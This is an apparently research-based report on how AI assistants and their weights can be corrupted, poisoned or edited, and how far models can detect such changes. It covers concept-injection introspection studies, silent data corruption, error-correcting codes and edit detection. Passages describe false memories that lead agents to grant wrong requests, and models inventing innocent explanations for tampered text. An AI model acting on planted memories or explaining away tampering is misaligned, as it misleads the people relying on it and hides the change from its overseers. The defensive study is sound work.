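A contradiction check finds notes that contradict each other, as the old and new boiler notes do. It misses a false note if no other note covers the same subject, and it cannot show which of two conflicting notes is wrong. A reliable outside source can settle the matter. When Kwon gave three models a staff directory with Alice's true status, they wrongly granted no requests and still approved her legitimate ones. The directory was correct by design, so the test does not show what happens when the second source is also wrong. For the boiler, the manufacturer's warranty register would be a useful second source, but another note from the same phone call would not.

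Quarantine keeps a doubtful note out of use until someone or something has checked it. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a proposal from the security company Forcepoint to give each new memory a risk score, then reject or isolate the riskiest ones or ask the user about them. This could stop a sudden change to a firm's bank details, but it would probably miss a false note that looks routine or an honest mistake by a trusted customer.

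A warning label gives only weak protection against a false memory. In Kwon's tests with mem0, marking the false memory "unverified" reduced wrong grants from 72% of requests to between 28% and 52%. A direct instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrong grants, but the models then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. RIKA avoids this problem by leaving unconfirmed claims out of the file that the agent reads.

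Rollback returns the store to an earlier state. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) mentions two systems from July 2026: MemTX, which also repairs entries that depend on a bad one, and MemTxn, which can recover a complete earlier state. Rollback can undo corruption, poisoning or a bad rewrite, but only after someone has detected the damage and worked out when it began. Returning the whole file to its July state would also remove every true note from August. Rollback does not help with stale knowledge, because the older version is at least as outdated, and it cannot reverse a payment the firm has already made.

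These defences can also fail without any visible sign. Bhardwaj and colleagues found ten mechanisms in their own memory system that they had built and connected, but that had either no effect or one nobody could observe. None produced an error. One component was supposed to learn which search methods worked best, but after 5,657 uses its estimates were still at their starting values. Its count of uses had kept rising, so it appeared to be working. The developers found the fault by checking whether the estimates had changed. The heating firm could test its own safeguards similarly, by adding a harmless false note and checking whether they catch it.

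## Can a model tell from the inside what it has lost or what has been changed?

Most of the checks described so far rely on something outside the part of the system being tested, such as an answer key or an old copy. After the June update, a technician could more simply ask the heating assistant whether it is sure of the K20's pressure, or whether anything about the assistant itself has changed. The reply would be an introspective report, meaning a model's statement about its own internal state or processing. The report would be useful only if the assistant could assess its own knowledge or detect that it had been altered.

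### Confidence as a warning

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to an answer, or a number it states when asked. To measure calibration, a tester can sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

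ECE = Σ (n_g / n) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, n is the total number of answers, accuracy_g is the group's share of correct answers, and confidence_g is its average confidence. If the assistant is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and gets 76 right, the error is 0.14.

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models' answer probabilities were fairly well calibrated when the options came in a suitable format, according to Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). They could also train models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. Calibration still varies among newer models. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a study of deliberate knowledge removal, measured a calibration error of 0.144 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.077 for Gemma4-31B-Base. Temperature scaling, which divides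 a model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, lowered Qwen's error to 0.062 but barely changed Gemma's. The researchers needed 400 labelled examples to choose the constants, so the models did not correct their own confidence.

A model can lose knowledge and still be well calibrated. For example, a model that guesses at random on every four-option question and reports 25% confidence is perfectly calibrated. It would help the heating firm if the model's confidence dropped when it lost a fact, but whether that happens depends on what training does to the competing answers.

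Suppose the assistant chooses between five pressures, and the May weights give 1.5 bar a score of 6 and the others a score of 2. The usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives 1.5 bar a probability of 93%. If the June training lowers the score for 1.5 bar to 2, each pressure has a probability of 20%, and the low confidence is a warning. If the training also raises the score for 1.9 bar to 6, the assistant gives the wrong answer with 93% confidence.

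The closest evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), in which models stated their confidence from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. The study used the Brier score, the average of (c − o)², where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Fine-tuning generally raised the score, in one case by 14.7 points out of 100. A method that adapts the learning rate limited that rise to 9.1 points.

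One would expect a rise of this size from a model that becomes less accurate but stays just as confident. If a model is always 90% confident, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% raises its Brier score by 16 points. But the score also rises by 8 points if confidence falls from 80% to 60% in step with accuracy, so a worse score does not always mean worse calibration. The test also did not single out the facts that the models had forgotten, and the heating firm would need to know about those.

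Even a real drop in confidence is hard to recognise from the inside, because the assistant would need to know how confident it was in May to tell a fact it has lost from one it never learned.

### When every wording gives the same answer

The assistant could instead ask itself the question several ways and check whether the answers agree. If it didn't know and picked one of the five pressures at random each time, the chance of five matching answers would be 1 in 625. Agreement makes random guessing unlikely, but the assistant could still be recalling the same wrong figure each time.

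When a model forgets a fact, its wrong answers can share a cause. In tests by O'Neill and colleagues, they often contained material from a fact learned later. If the assistant has picked up "1.9 bar" from another boiler in the June manuals, it may repeat that value each time the question is reworded. Such borrowing may depend on the training method. When O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on varied examples of each fact, it appeared in only 1% of wrong answers, although that figure comes from just three lost facts.

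A false fact deliberately edited into the weights may be just as consistent, since a good edit is supposed to hold however the question is worded. Disagreement between answers is not clear evidence of damage either, because Elhelo and colleagues found that models often give a fact correctly in one format but not in another, even when no later training has damaged it.

### The feeling of knowing

A person who cannot recall a name may still sense that they know it and would recognise it, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing. This feeling can help the person distinguish a name they have forgotten from one they never knew, and it gives them a reason to keep searching their memory or to look the name up.

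People's judgements about their own memory can mislead them. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that these judgements can rest on shallow cues such as familiarity, rather than on access to the memory itself (cited in Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026, *Can LLMs Introspect?*).

Language models may rely on similar cues. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models predicted whether their stored knowledge or a contrary claim in the prompt would influence them more. A simple classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the models or better. The classifier had no access to the models' internal state, so the task did not require it. If the assistant has doubts about the K20 because old boilers are obscure, it will have had the same doubts in May, and losing the fact will not increase them.

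Lindsey describes a case study in which the mechanism that judged whether a model knew a name appeared to work separately from those that retrieved facts about it. If they are separate, an update could damage one and spare the other. An assistant that still recognised "K20" strongly but had little confidence in any particular pressure for it would have something like a feeling of knowing. That recognition might also lead it to answer when it should not.

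A person with a name on the tip of their tongue can fail to produce any name, but a language model always has some highest-scoring answer. For the model to say "I don't know", that response has to score higher than the wrong answers. Developers can train for this by collecting questions that a model gets wrong and teaching it to decline them. But a collection made in May would leave out questions the model could answer then, including any whose answers it has since lost.

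### Injecting a concept

To test whether a model notices an alteration, researchers have to know exactly what they altered. Lindsey used a method called concept injection, which changes a model's activations (the numbers the network recomputes for each text) but not its weights.

The researcher first records the activations in one layer as the model reads a request such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average for requests about other words. The difference, v, represents bread. While the model answers a different question, the researcher adds v to the activations h in that layer:

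h′ = h + α · v

where α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explains that researchers can inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one, and if so, what it is about. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports the injection before it mentions the concept. Otherwise it could notice that it keeps writing about bread and work out the rest.

When Lindsey injected concepts into Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, it succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's released models made no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When Lindsey injected random directions instead of concepts, Opus 4.1 noticed 9 of 100, and only at a much greater strength.

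At these rates, a "no" is weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half of all trials include an injection, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. A "yes" is much stronger evidence, but its value depends on how rare alterations are. Even with no false alarms in a hundred trials, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. If it were 1% and somebody altered one conversation in a thousand, there would be about 50 false alarms for every correct "yes".

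The prompt also helped the model by describing what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model seemed to notice the injection in just 2 of 50 injection trials.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes close to forging a memory. He put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word did not have a similar effect. The model was apparently comparing the word with a trace of what it had been about to say. This trace serves as a reference but is not in trusted memory, so an experimenter can change both the trace and the word to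 make them agree.

### Detection in open models

Three papers have since found similar abilities in open-weight models: *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026). The table gives the share of trials in which each model reported an injection.

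| Experiment | Model and condition | With an injection | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, with an explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% |
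| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3 235B, best layer | 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 0 of 50 |

The rates are not strictly comparable because Lindsey also required the model to name the concept, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" instead of counting replies.

Macar and colleagues traced how Gemma detects an injection. Some internal features, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "no" by default. An injection activates many other features, each weak evidence that something is unusual, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

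This mechanism develops in training, so training might also damage it. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B at several stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the model reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often in trials with one than in trials without one. After preference training, it reported an injection 9.8 points more often in trials with one. The June update could therefore change the assistant's ability to notice alterations, although these experiments did not test monthly updates of that kind.

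A model may also fail to report what it has detected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept during the first exchange of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked about it. In Qwen's later layers, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, but it dropped sharply in the last two or three layers before the answer. When the model was given a document explaining how a model might gain access to its earlier states, some of the signal reached the answer, but the same document reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with 70 billion weights from 75.2% to 37.9%.

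In some trials, the researchers falsely told Qwen that they had fine-tuned its weights. When Qwen also had the explanatory document, it told altered from unaltered conversations with 84% accuracy under this false description, compared with 70% under the true one. Apparently, it could detect a change but couldn't tell whether the change was a temporary one in its activations or a lasting one in its weights.

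### Random damage

An injected concept makes a model more likely to talk about that concept, which makes its reports harder to interpret. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using disturbances with no meaning. Dropout sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each activation.

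The researchers showed eight open models two sentences, disturbed the activations for one of them and asked which sentence had been disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. The models could still answer simple questions about the sentences, so they were not just choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

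When the models were given a single sentence, they had nothing to compare it with. When there was no disturbance, no model reported one in more than 12.6% of trials. At the highest strengths of dropout and noise that left the models able to answer simple questions, most reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9% of the time. An OLMo model rarely answered "yes" because preference training had made it less likely to do so when uncertain.

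These disturbances resemble faulty hardware more than forgetting, because they affected every layer and nearly every number in the sentence's activations. An update could replace one boiler's pressure with another's without making any activation look unusual.

### A bias towards "yes"

Detection results can be misleading if an injection makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026). The model appeared to detect 97.3% of early, strong injections. But these injections raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 for questions about an injected thought and by 3.22 for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two increases had a correlation of 0.999.

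Larger models do not seem to have such a general bias toward answering "yes". Lindsey asked similar control questions, as did Lederman and Mahowald, and both studies found little or no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald did find a narrower bias when the question resembled the injection prompt. At one setting, their Qwen model reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. It reported injected thoughts more often, so the bias explains only part of its success there. At many other layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

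Asking a model where an alteration is, rather than whether there is one, avoids the bias towards "yes". Hahami and colleagues put an injection into one of ten sentences, and the same small Llama model identified the sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only when the injection was in the early layers. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) included "none" among the possible answers. Three models found the right position in 44–66% of trials on average and correctly answered "none" in 63–89% of trials without an injection. One group of components controlled whether the model reported a change, and another helped select the position. Suppressing the first group could stop the model from reporting a change even when the second had located it.

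Finding the altered sentence may not require much insight, because the injection leaves an obvious trace and the model mainly has to learn to report it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to find the sentence from the activations of an OLMo model with 32 billion weights. When the model's weights were still random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, against 11% by chance. Early in the model's training, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, the classifier reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%.

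These tests also let the model find the sentence that differs by comparing it with the others, which pass through the network unaltered. Forgetting allows no such comparison, because every sentence after the June update passes through the same changed weights.

### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald's models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Of Qwen's wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect something unusual without reading its content, then fill in a likely answer. At best, Qwen named the right concept 13.9% of the time and Llama 12.9%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had more success when they offered a list of nine concepts. Under one prompt, their model nearly always identified programming but never cats or bread.

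Singh and colleagues argue that the models may not be detecting internal alterations. They added trials in which they pushed a model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations. Four open models often reported these trials as injections, even when instructed to distinguish prompting from injection. A general sense that something is odd would explain both these errors and the successes in Lindsey's experiment. They point out that a system could detect interventions just by printing "my activations were altered" whenever its activations grew too large, without monitoring itself in any deeper sense.

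Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if the report depends on that change and does not simply translate it into words. For memory integrity, the false alarms matter more than this disagreement. Even a simple, shallow rule would be very useful if it caught every corrupted fact. But an assistant that raised an alarm whenever a customer wrote something strange would not be useful, and if it could not identify the affected fact, the developer would have to test them all.

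### Eight models at chance

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used a wider set of controls. He gave eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion weights, questions from ordinary benchmarks, altered their activations at layer 16, and asked whether their computation had changed. In sham runs, the models got the same questions but their activations were not altered. Other runs introduced a random disturbance. An unaltered copy of each model also answered from the visible text alone, which showed how much an outsider could guess.

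Ferrara measured the reports by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It can be written as

AUROC = P(altered run scores higher than sham run) + ½ · P(tie)

where the score is how strongly the model reports a change. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For plain yes-or-no reports, this simplifies to (1 + H − F)/2, where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. A model that always says "yes" has H = F = 1 and scores 0.5. Opus 4.1's rates of 20% and 0% would give 0.6.

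Across 508 pairs of altered and sham runs, the eight models together did no better than chance at telling the two apart. Ferrara then tested two of the models on 11,216 pairs. Their AUROC was 0.5007, and the data ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B answered "no" almost every time. Mistral-7B answered "yes" in 94.9% of altered runs, but also in 89.5% of sham runs. A further test on three models, with alterations at other depths and in other components, also found no useful ability to detect the changes.

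The information was nevertheless in the activations. A probe trained on them distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, where chance was 50%. Probes at later layers made no errors on 48 test runs. Ferrara also fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report such changes. The copy then answered correctly in all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, with alterations that were not in its training. The test can therefore detect an accurate report when a model is able to make one.

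The original Qwen's stated confidence was one indirect sign of a change. When the model answered that nothing had changed, its confidence averaged 62% after an alteration and 86% after a sham run. Confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.647. This was the largest of eight such results, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that a monitor could learn more from the model's confidence than from its answer.

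Ferrara's results are compatible with the successes in much larger models. His prompt also required a reply in a fixed data format, and Macar and colleagues found that a rigid format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B, though not in a larger Qwen model. The models in Ferrara's test did show some sensitivity. Phi-4 reported a change in 58% of runs with a random disturbance, compared with 29.5% of runs with the intended alteration. The test firmly shows only that small models, asked in this way, gave no useful warning of these particular alterations.

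### Training a model to notice

Ferrara's fine-tuned Qwen is one of several models that have learned to report alterations. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained DeepSeek-7B with injections of 40 concepts, each at a single token, and an equal number of examples without an injection. He then tested it on 20 new concepts. Before training, the model detected and named the concept in 0.4% of trials. After training, it did so in 85% of trials at the weakest injection strength and 55% at the strongest, where it tended to repeat itself. It made no false alarms in 60 trials. The 85% comes from only 20 trials, so the true rate could be about 64% to 95%.

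Macar and colleagues achieved a similar improvement without retraining the whole model. They learned a single list of numbers to add to Gemma's activations, and adding it raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. They suggest that this mainly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects.

Such training can have side effects. Macar and colleagues cite a later study by Fonseca Rivera and David Africa in which models trained to detect injections became worse at refusing requests. A trained detector also depends on its training examples. Both studies tested new concepts but injected them in much the same way as in training. Success on these tests does not show that the model would notice a disk error in its weights or a fact it had forgotten.

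### Words the model did not choose

An alteration can also affect text that the model can read back. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing, so the model based each later word on the altered text. Nineteen open models answered 100 simple questions with 101 different replacements, and three language models judged the results.

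Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies mentioned that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% mentioned that it had been substituted. The explanations tended to be innocent. One was that the model had been trying to be playful, and another was that the user's question contained a typing error. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word.

Cetoli also measured surprisal, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word it produced. After a substitution, average surprisal rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Cetoli takes this as a sign that the models register the interference internally. The rise is weak evidence of self-monitoring, because an odd word makes the text after it harder to predict no matter who wrote the word. Cetoli also did not warn the models that anyone might interfere, or ask them about it.

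Invented explanations can hide tampering with an agent's notes. If the heating assistant finds a strange line in its own file, it may assume it wrote the line by mistake and correct it, when it should report that someone might have changed the file.

### Changes that stay in the weights

Almost all these experiments briefly alter activations or text and leave the weights intact, so the model can use undamaged weights to judge whether its activations are unusual. In Gemma, for example, the weights determine which activity counts as normal in a given context. Forgetting changes those weights, so it can also change what counts as normal. The assistant has no May activations to compare with its June ones, and the processing that produces "1.9 bar" may be entirely ordinary for the June weights.

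Some models can describe a lasting change without being trained to do so. Lindsey cites work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make risky decisions and found that the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. But a model can describe this present tendency without knowing that it was ever more cautious. A lost fact is harder to report, because there may be no tendency left to describe.

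Other researchers have trained models to report changes to their weights. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the method in these terms:

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

where θ₀ is the original model's weights and τᵢ is the change made by one round of fine-tuning. A developer makes many fine-tuned versions, each with a known change in behaviour, and trains an adapter, a small add-on to the network, on questions about those changes. The developer then attaches the same adapter to a new version and asks what is different about it. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) reports that models with such an adapter can describe their changes in coherent sentences. *Imprint Reader* (2026) produces descriptions of factual and behavioural changes from the weight update itself, which requires the weights from both before and after.

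Of all this work, the adapter comes closest to reporting lasting damage from the inside, but it learns from changes that somebody has already identified and labelled. Forgetting the K20's pressure, by contrast, is an accidental side effect of learning something else. To train an adapter to report such losses, the developer would first have to run many updates and test what each one made the model forget.

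A direct test could adapt Ferrara's sham runs. The developer would make two updates of similar size from the May weights, one that removes the model's knowledge of the K20's pressure and one that leaves it intact, then ask both versions whether they have lost anything about old boilers. With enough pairs, the AUROC would measure how well the reports distinguish the versions that lost the knowledge from those that kept it. The assistant could not run this test on itself, because the test requires the May weights and an answer key showing what each version had lost.

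## How are damaged or edited weights found and repaired?

The heating assistant's weights should not change between monthly updates. A failed memory chip or an unauthorised edit can still change them, and a faulty processor can write wrong values to them during an update. Deliberate edits need different defences from chance faults because a person can alter both the weights and their safeguards.

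### What one flipped bit does

Many language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit holds the sign s, eight hold the exponent e and seven hold the fraction m. The value is

x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/128)

For the weight 0.5, s is 0, e is 126 (01111110 in binary) and m is 0. The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
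| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

An exponent bit that changes from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight towards zero, so the error is never larger than the weight. The error from a change from 0 to 1 has no such limit. Nearly all weights are smaller than 2, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping it produces either an enormous number or an invalid one.

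In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in Llama-3.2-1B as it answered four-option questions. Flips in the sign and fraction bits had little effect until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong. With an average of 1.5 flips per run in the highest exponent bit, 10 of 100 runs fell to nearly random guessing. One run still did so with an average of 0.15 flips, which suggests that a single flip can be enough. Most of these flips hit the model's activations, which far outnumber its weights in a run.

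*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports a similar pattern in float16, another 16-bit format. A flip in the highest exponent bit during a model's calculations cut its accuracy on yes-or-no questions to 62.79%, while a flip in any other bit left it at 80.46% or higher. Attackers can choose the most damaging bits. *BitFlipScope* (2025) cites an attack that cut an 8-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy from 67.3% to zero with three flips.

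If errors in stored weights behave like errors elsewhere in the calculation, a random bit flip will usually do either almost no harm or so much that any test reveals it.

### Wrong results without an alarm

A processor with a hidden defect can return a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. If this happens during training, the wrong result enters the weights. The memory chips then store the corrupted weights without error, and a fingerprint taken after the update will match them.

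Such faults are rare in any one device but common in large training runs. Meta has found them in about one silicon device in a thousand, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 confirmed incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million hours of monitored work by GPUs, the processors that train most large models. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical problems and silent corruption caused 37 unexpected interruptions, or 5.5% of the total.

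Testing the hardware in advance finds only some of the defects. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters, reports that standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such devices. A quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs went into service, but 40% appeared only about a year later. Repeated testing is slow. Meta (2025) needs 45 to 60 days to run one of its scheduled tests on all its machines. A faulty GPU may also pass a test because the fault doesn't show every time. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong.

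Developers also watch for sudden jumps in the training error, but the most lasting damage may not cause one. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into different parts of two small language models during training. Faults in most of the forward calculations caused a visible jump that later training largely corrected. Faults in the calculations that determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier token caused only a small jump, but left the largest error at the end of training. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes a similar problem on real faulty machines, where the training error stayed much the same while the weights drifted from their correct values.

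These cases have no earlier copy of the correct result, so the result has to be checked against a second calculation. Xia and colleagues run the attention calculations twice and compare short fingerprints of the results. Together with two other safeguards, this kept training close to a fault-free run and added 1.65–6.76% to the running time. Repeating a calculation on the same processor misses any fault that produces the same wrong result both times. Zheng and colleagues instead compare identical runs on different GPUs, because they cannot assume that any single GPU is reliable.

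Lei and colleagues reduce the cost with a checksum, a short summary that should come out the same by two routes. If A and B are matrices and **1** is a column of ones, then

(A · B) · **1** = A · (B · **1**)

The system checks a matrix multiplication by adding up each row of the product and comparing the results with the same totals calculated without the full multiplication, which takes much less computation. Both faults and rounding can cause mismatches, so the system repeats a suspicious calculation before it reports a fault. The system slowed training by 0.86%.

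### Correcting errors with extra bits

Extra bits calculated while stored data are still correct can serve as a built-in reference. The simplest is a parity bit, the odd-or-even check in Shirey's example, which can reveal that a bit has flipped but not which one. In 1950, Richard Hamming used several overlapping parity checks to locate the flipped bit.

A seven-bit Hamming code stores the data bits 1011 in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of ones in its group even.

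| Position of check bit | Positions in its group | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 |

The stored word is 0110011. If position 6 flips, the word becomes 0110001. The first group still has an even number of ones, but the other two do not. The failed check bits are at positions 2 and 4, which add up to 6, the position of the error.

The code cannot correct two flipped bits. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, and the decoder wrongly flips position 5. It then reads the data as 0101, with three of the four bits wrong. One more parity bit, covering the whole word, prevents this mistake. After two flips, the overall parity is still even but some checks fail, so the decoder can report an uncorrectable error.

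GPU memory commonly uses a larger code of this kind, with 16 check bits for every 256 data bits. Ko and colleagues point out that one defective component can corrupt 32 neighbouring bits at once, which is more than the code can correct. They cite a 54-day training run on 16,384 GPUs in which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times. Their method uses the same 16 check bits to protect only the approximate size of each number. When an error moves a number into a different range, it substitutes a typical value from the correct range. The exact weight is lost, but the remaining error is small.

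A developer with more storage can keep three full copies of the weights and take a majority vote on each bit. If each copy has a probability p of being wrong at a given bit, and the errors are independent, the vote fails when two or three copies are wrong:

P(failure) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For p = 1%, this is about 0.03%. If p is 50%, voting makes no difference, and above that it makes matters worse.

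Both methods assume that errors are few and independent. Suppose a single event, such as a faulty copying program, also has a 0.1% chance of damaging all three copies in the same way. The vote now fails about 0.13% of the time, and more copies made by the same program will not help. Real hardware errors can also cluster. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated defects in a data-centre GPU. Fewer than 40% of the events that flipped bits flipped only one bit, and the positions of the damaged values followed a regular pattern.

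### Memory made of unreliable parts

Voting also depends on the circuit that counts the votes. In 1956, John von Neumann showed that voting can still work when this circuit's components sometimes fail. His design carries each signal on a bundle of wires and repeatedly takes majorities among them. If the components' failure rate is below a threshold, a larger bundle makes the result more reliable.

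Andrei Toom later found a simple rule by which a grid of unreliable cells can remember one bit. Every cell starts with the same value, 0 or 1. At each step, each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour (*Squeezing codes*, 2025).

Suppose that noise turns a two-by-two block of ones into zeros. The north-eastern cell still has ones to its north and east, so it returns to 1 at the next step. The north-western and south-eastern cells then have ones to their north and east too, and recover at the second step. The last cell recovers at the third. If each cell instead took the majority value among itself and all four of its neighbours, the block would never shrink, because three of the five values counted for each cell in it would be zeros.

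*A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) gives a simplified proof that this memory is stable. If faults are rare enough, most cells in an infinite grid keep the original value indefinitely, even though every cell can fail at every step. A finite grid eventually loses the value, but the expected time before this happens grows very quickly with the size of the grid. Gács also found a far more complicated design that works in a single row of cells. Groups of cells act as larger, more reliable cells, which form groups in turn. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* explains that the individual parts in such designs do not have to become more reliable as the device grows.

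The method can protect calculations as well as storage. *Fault Tolerance in Cellular Automata at High Fault Rates* (2007) describes a four-dimensional grid that combines Toom's rule with a rule for computing, and can run any program with few errors if faults are rare enough. All these designs must discard information, because a majority vote removes the traces of each error. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) describes how systems that never discard information quickly lose what they store when exposed to noise.

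These designs depend on a limit to the noise, though they seem to do without trusted memory because none needs a perfectly reliable part. The usual condition is that the probability of any k chosen cells all failing is at most εᵏ, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, the probability that ten chosen cells all fail is at most 10⁻²⁰. Toom's proof holds even if an adversary decides what the failing cells do, provided that failures remain this rare.

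An intruder who can write to the whole grid is not bound by that limit and could set every cell to 0 in one step. The rule would then preserve the zeros as reliably as it had preserved the ones. Three copies of the assistant's weights have the same weakness if one password gives access to all of them.

### Finding an edited fact

An intruder could also use knowledge editing to change only the pressure the model gives for the K20, from 1.5 to 1.9 bar. A fingerprint or saved copy of the weights that the intruder could not alter would expose the edit, as it would any other corruption between updates. Without either, the developer has to look for traces of editing in the weights or in the model's behaviour.

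*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) tested whether a simple classifier could find such traces in two older language models. The classifier used the model's internal activity and next-word probabilities, and was trained on 126 facts, half of them edited. It did best on edits made with ROME, a method that makes the model unusually confident of the new answer. Its F1 score, which combines the share of edits it caught with the share of flagged facts that had been edited, reached 98% on these edits. For another method, MEND, the score ranged from 53.6% to 81.4%, where random guessing would score about 50%. To use the classifier, the developer also has to know which editing method the intruder used.

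Even the classifier with the 98% result would raise many false alarms in practice, because edited facts would be much rarer than in the test, where they made up half. The test figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited facts. At that rate, if an intruder had edited one fact in a thousand, the developer would get roughly 14 false alarms for every edit found.

The changed weights can reveal more about an edit than the model's answers do. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inferred the inserted answer from the edited weights alone with up to 99% accuracy, without knowing which question the edit concerned. They also reversed up to 94% of the edits without any information about them.

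A model often retains the old answer after its weights are edited. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, trained a single mask that switches off some of the weights that editing had changed. It reversed more than 70% of edits it had not been trained on, so different edits apparently suppress old facts through the same small set of weights. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, left the weights unchanged and learned a reusable addition to the prompt. Across three models and five editing methods, it recovered 80.07% of the held-out facts. Most of these edits therefore blocked access to the old facts without erasing them.

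Recovering the old answer does not show that it is right. If the developer had made the edit to update an outdated pressure, these methods would undo the update, so the developer still needs a list of authorised edits.

### A model that repaired a copy of itself

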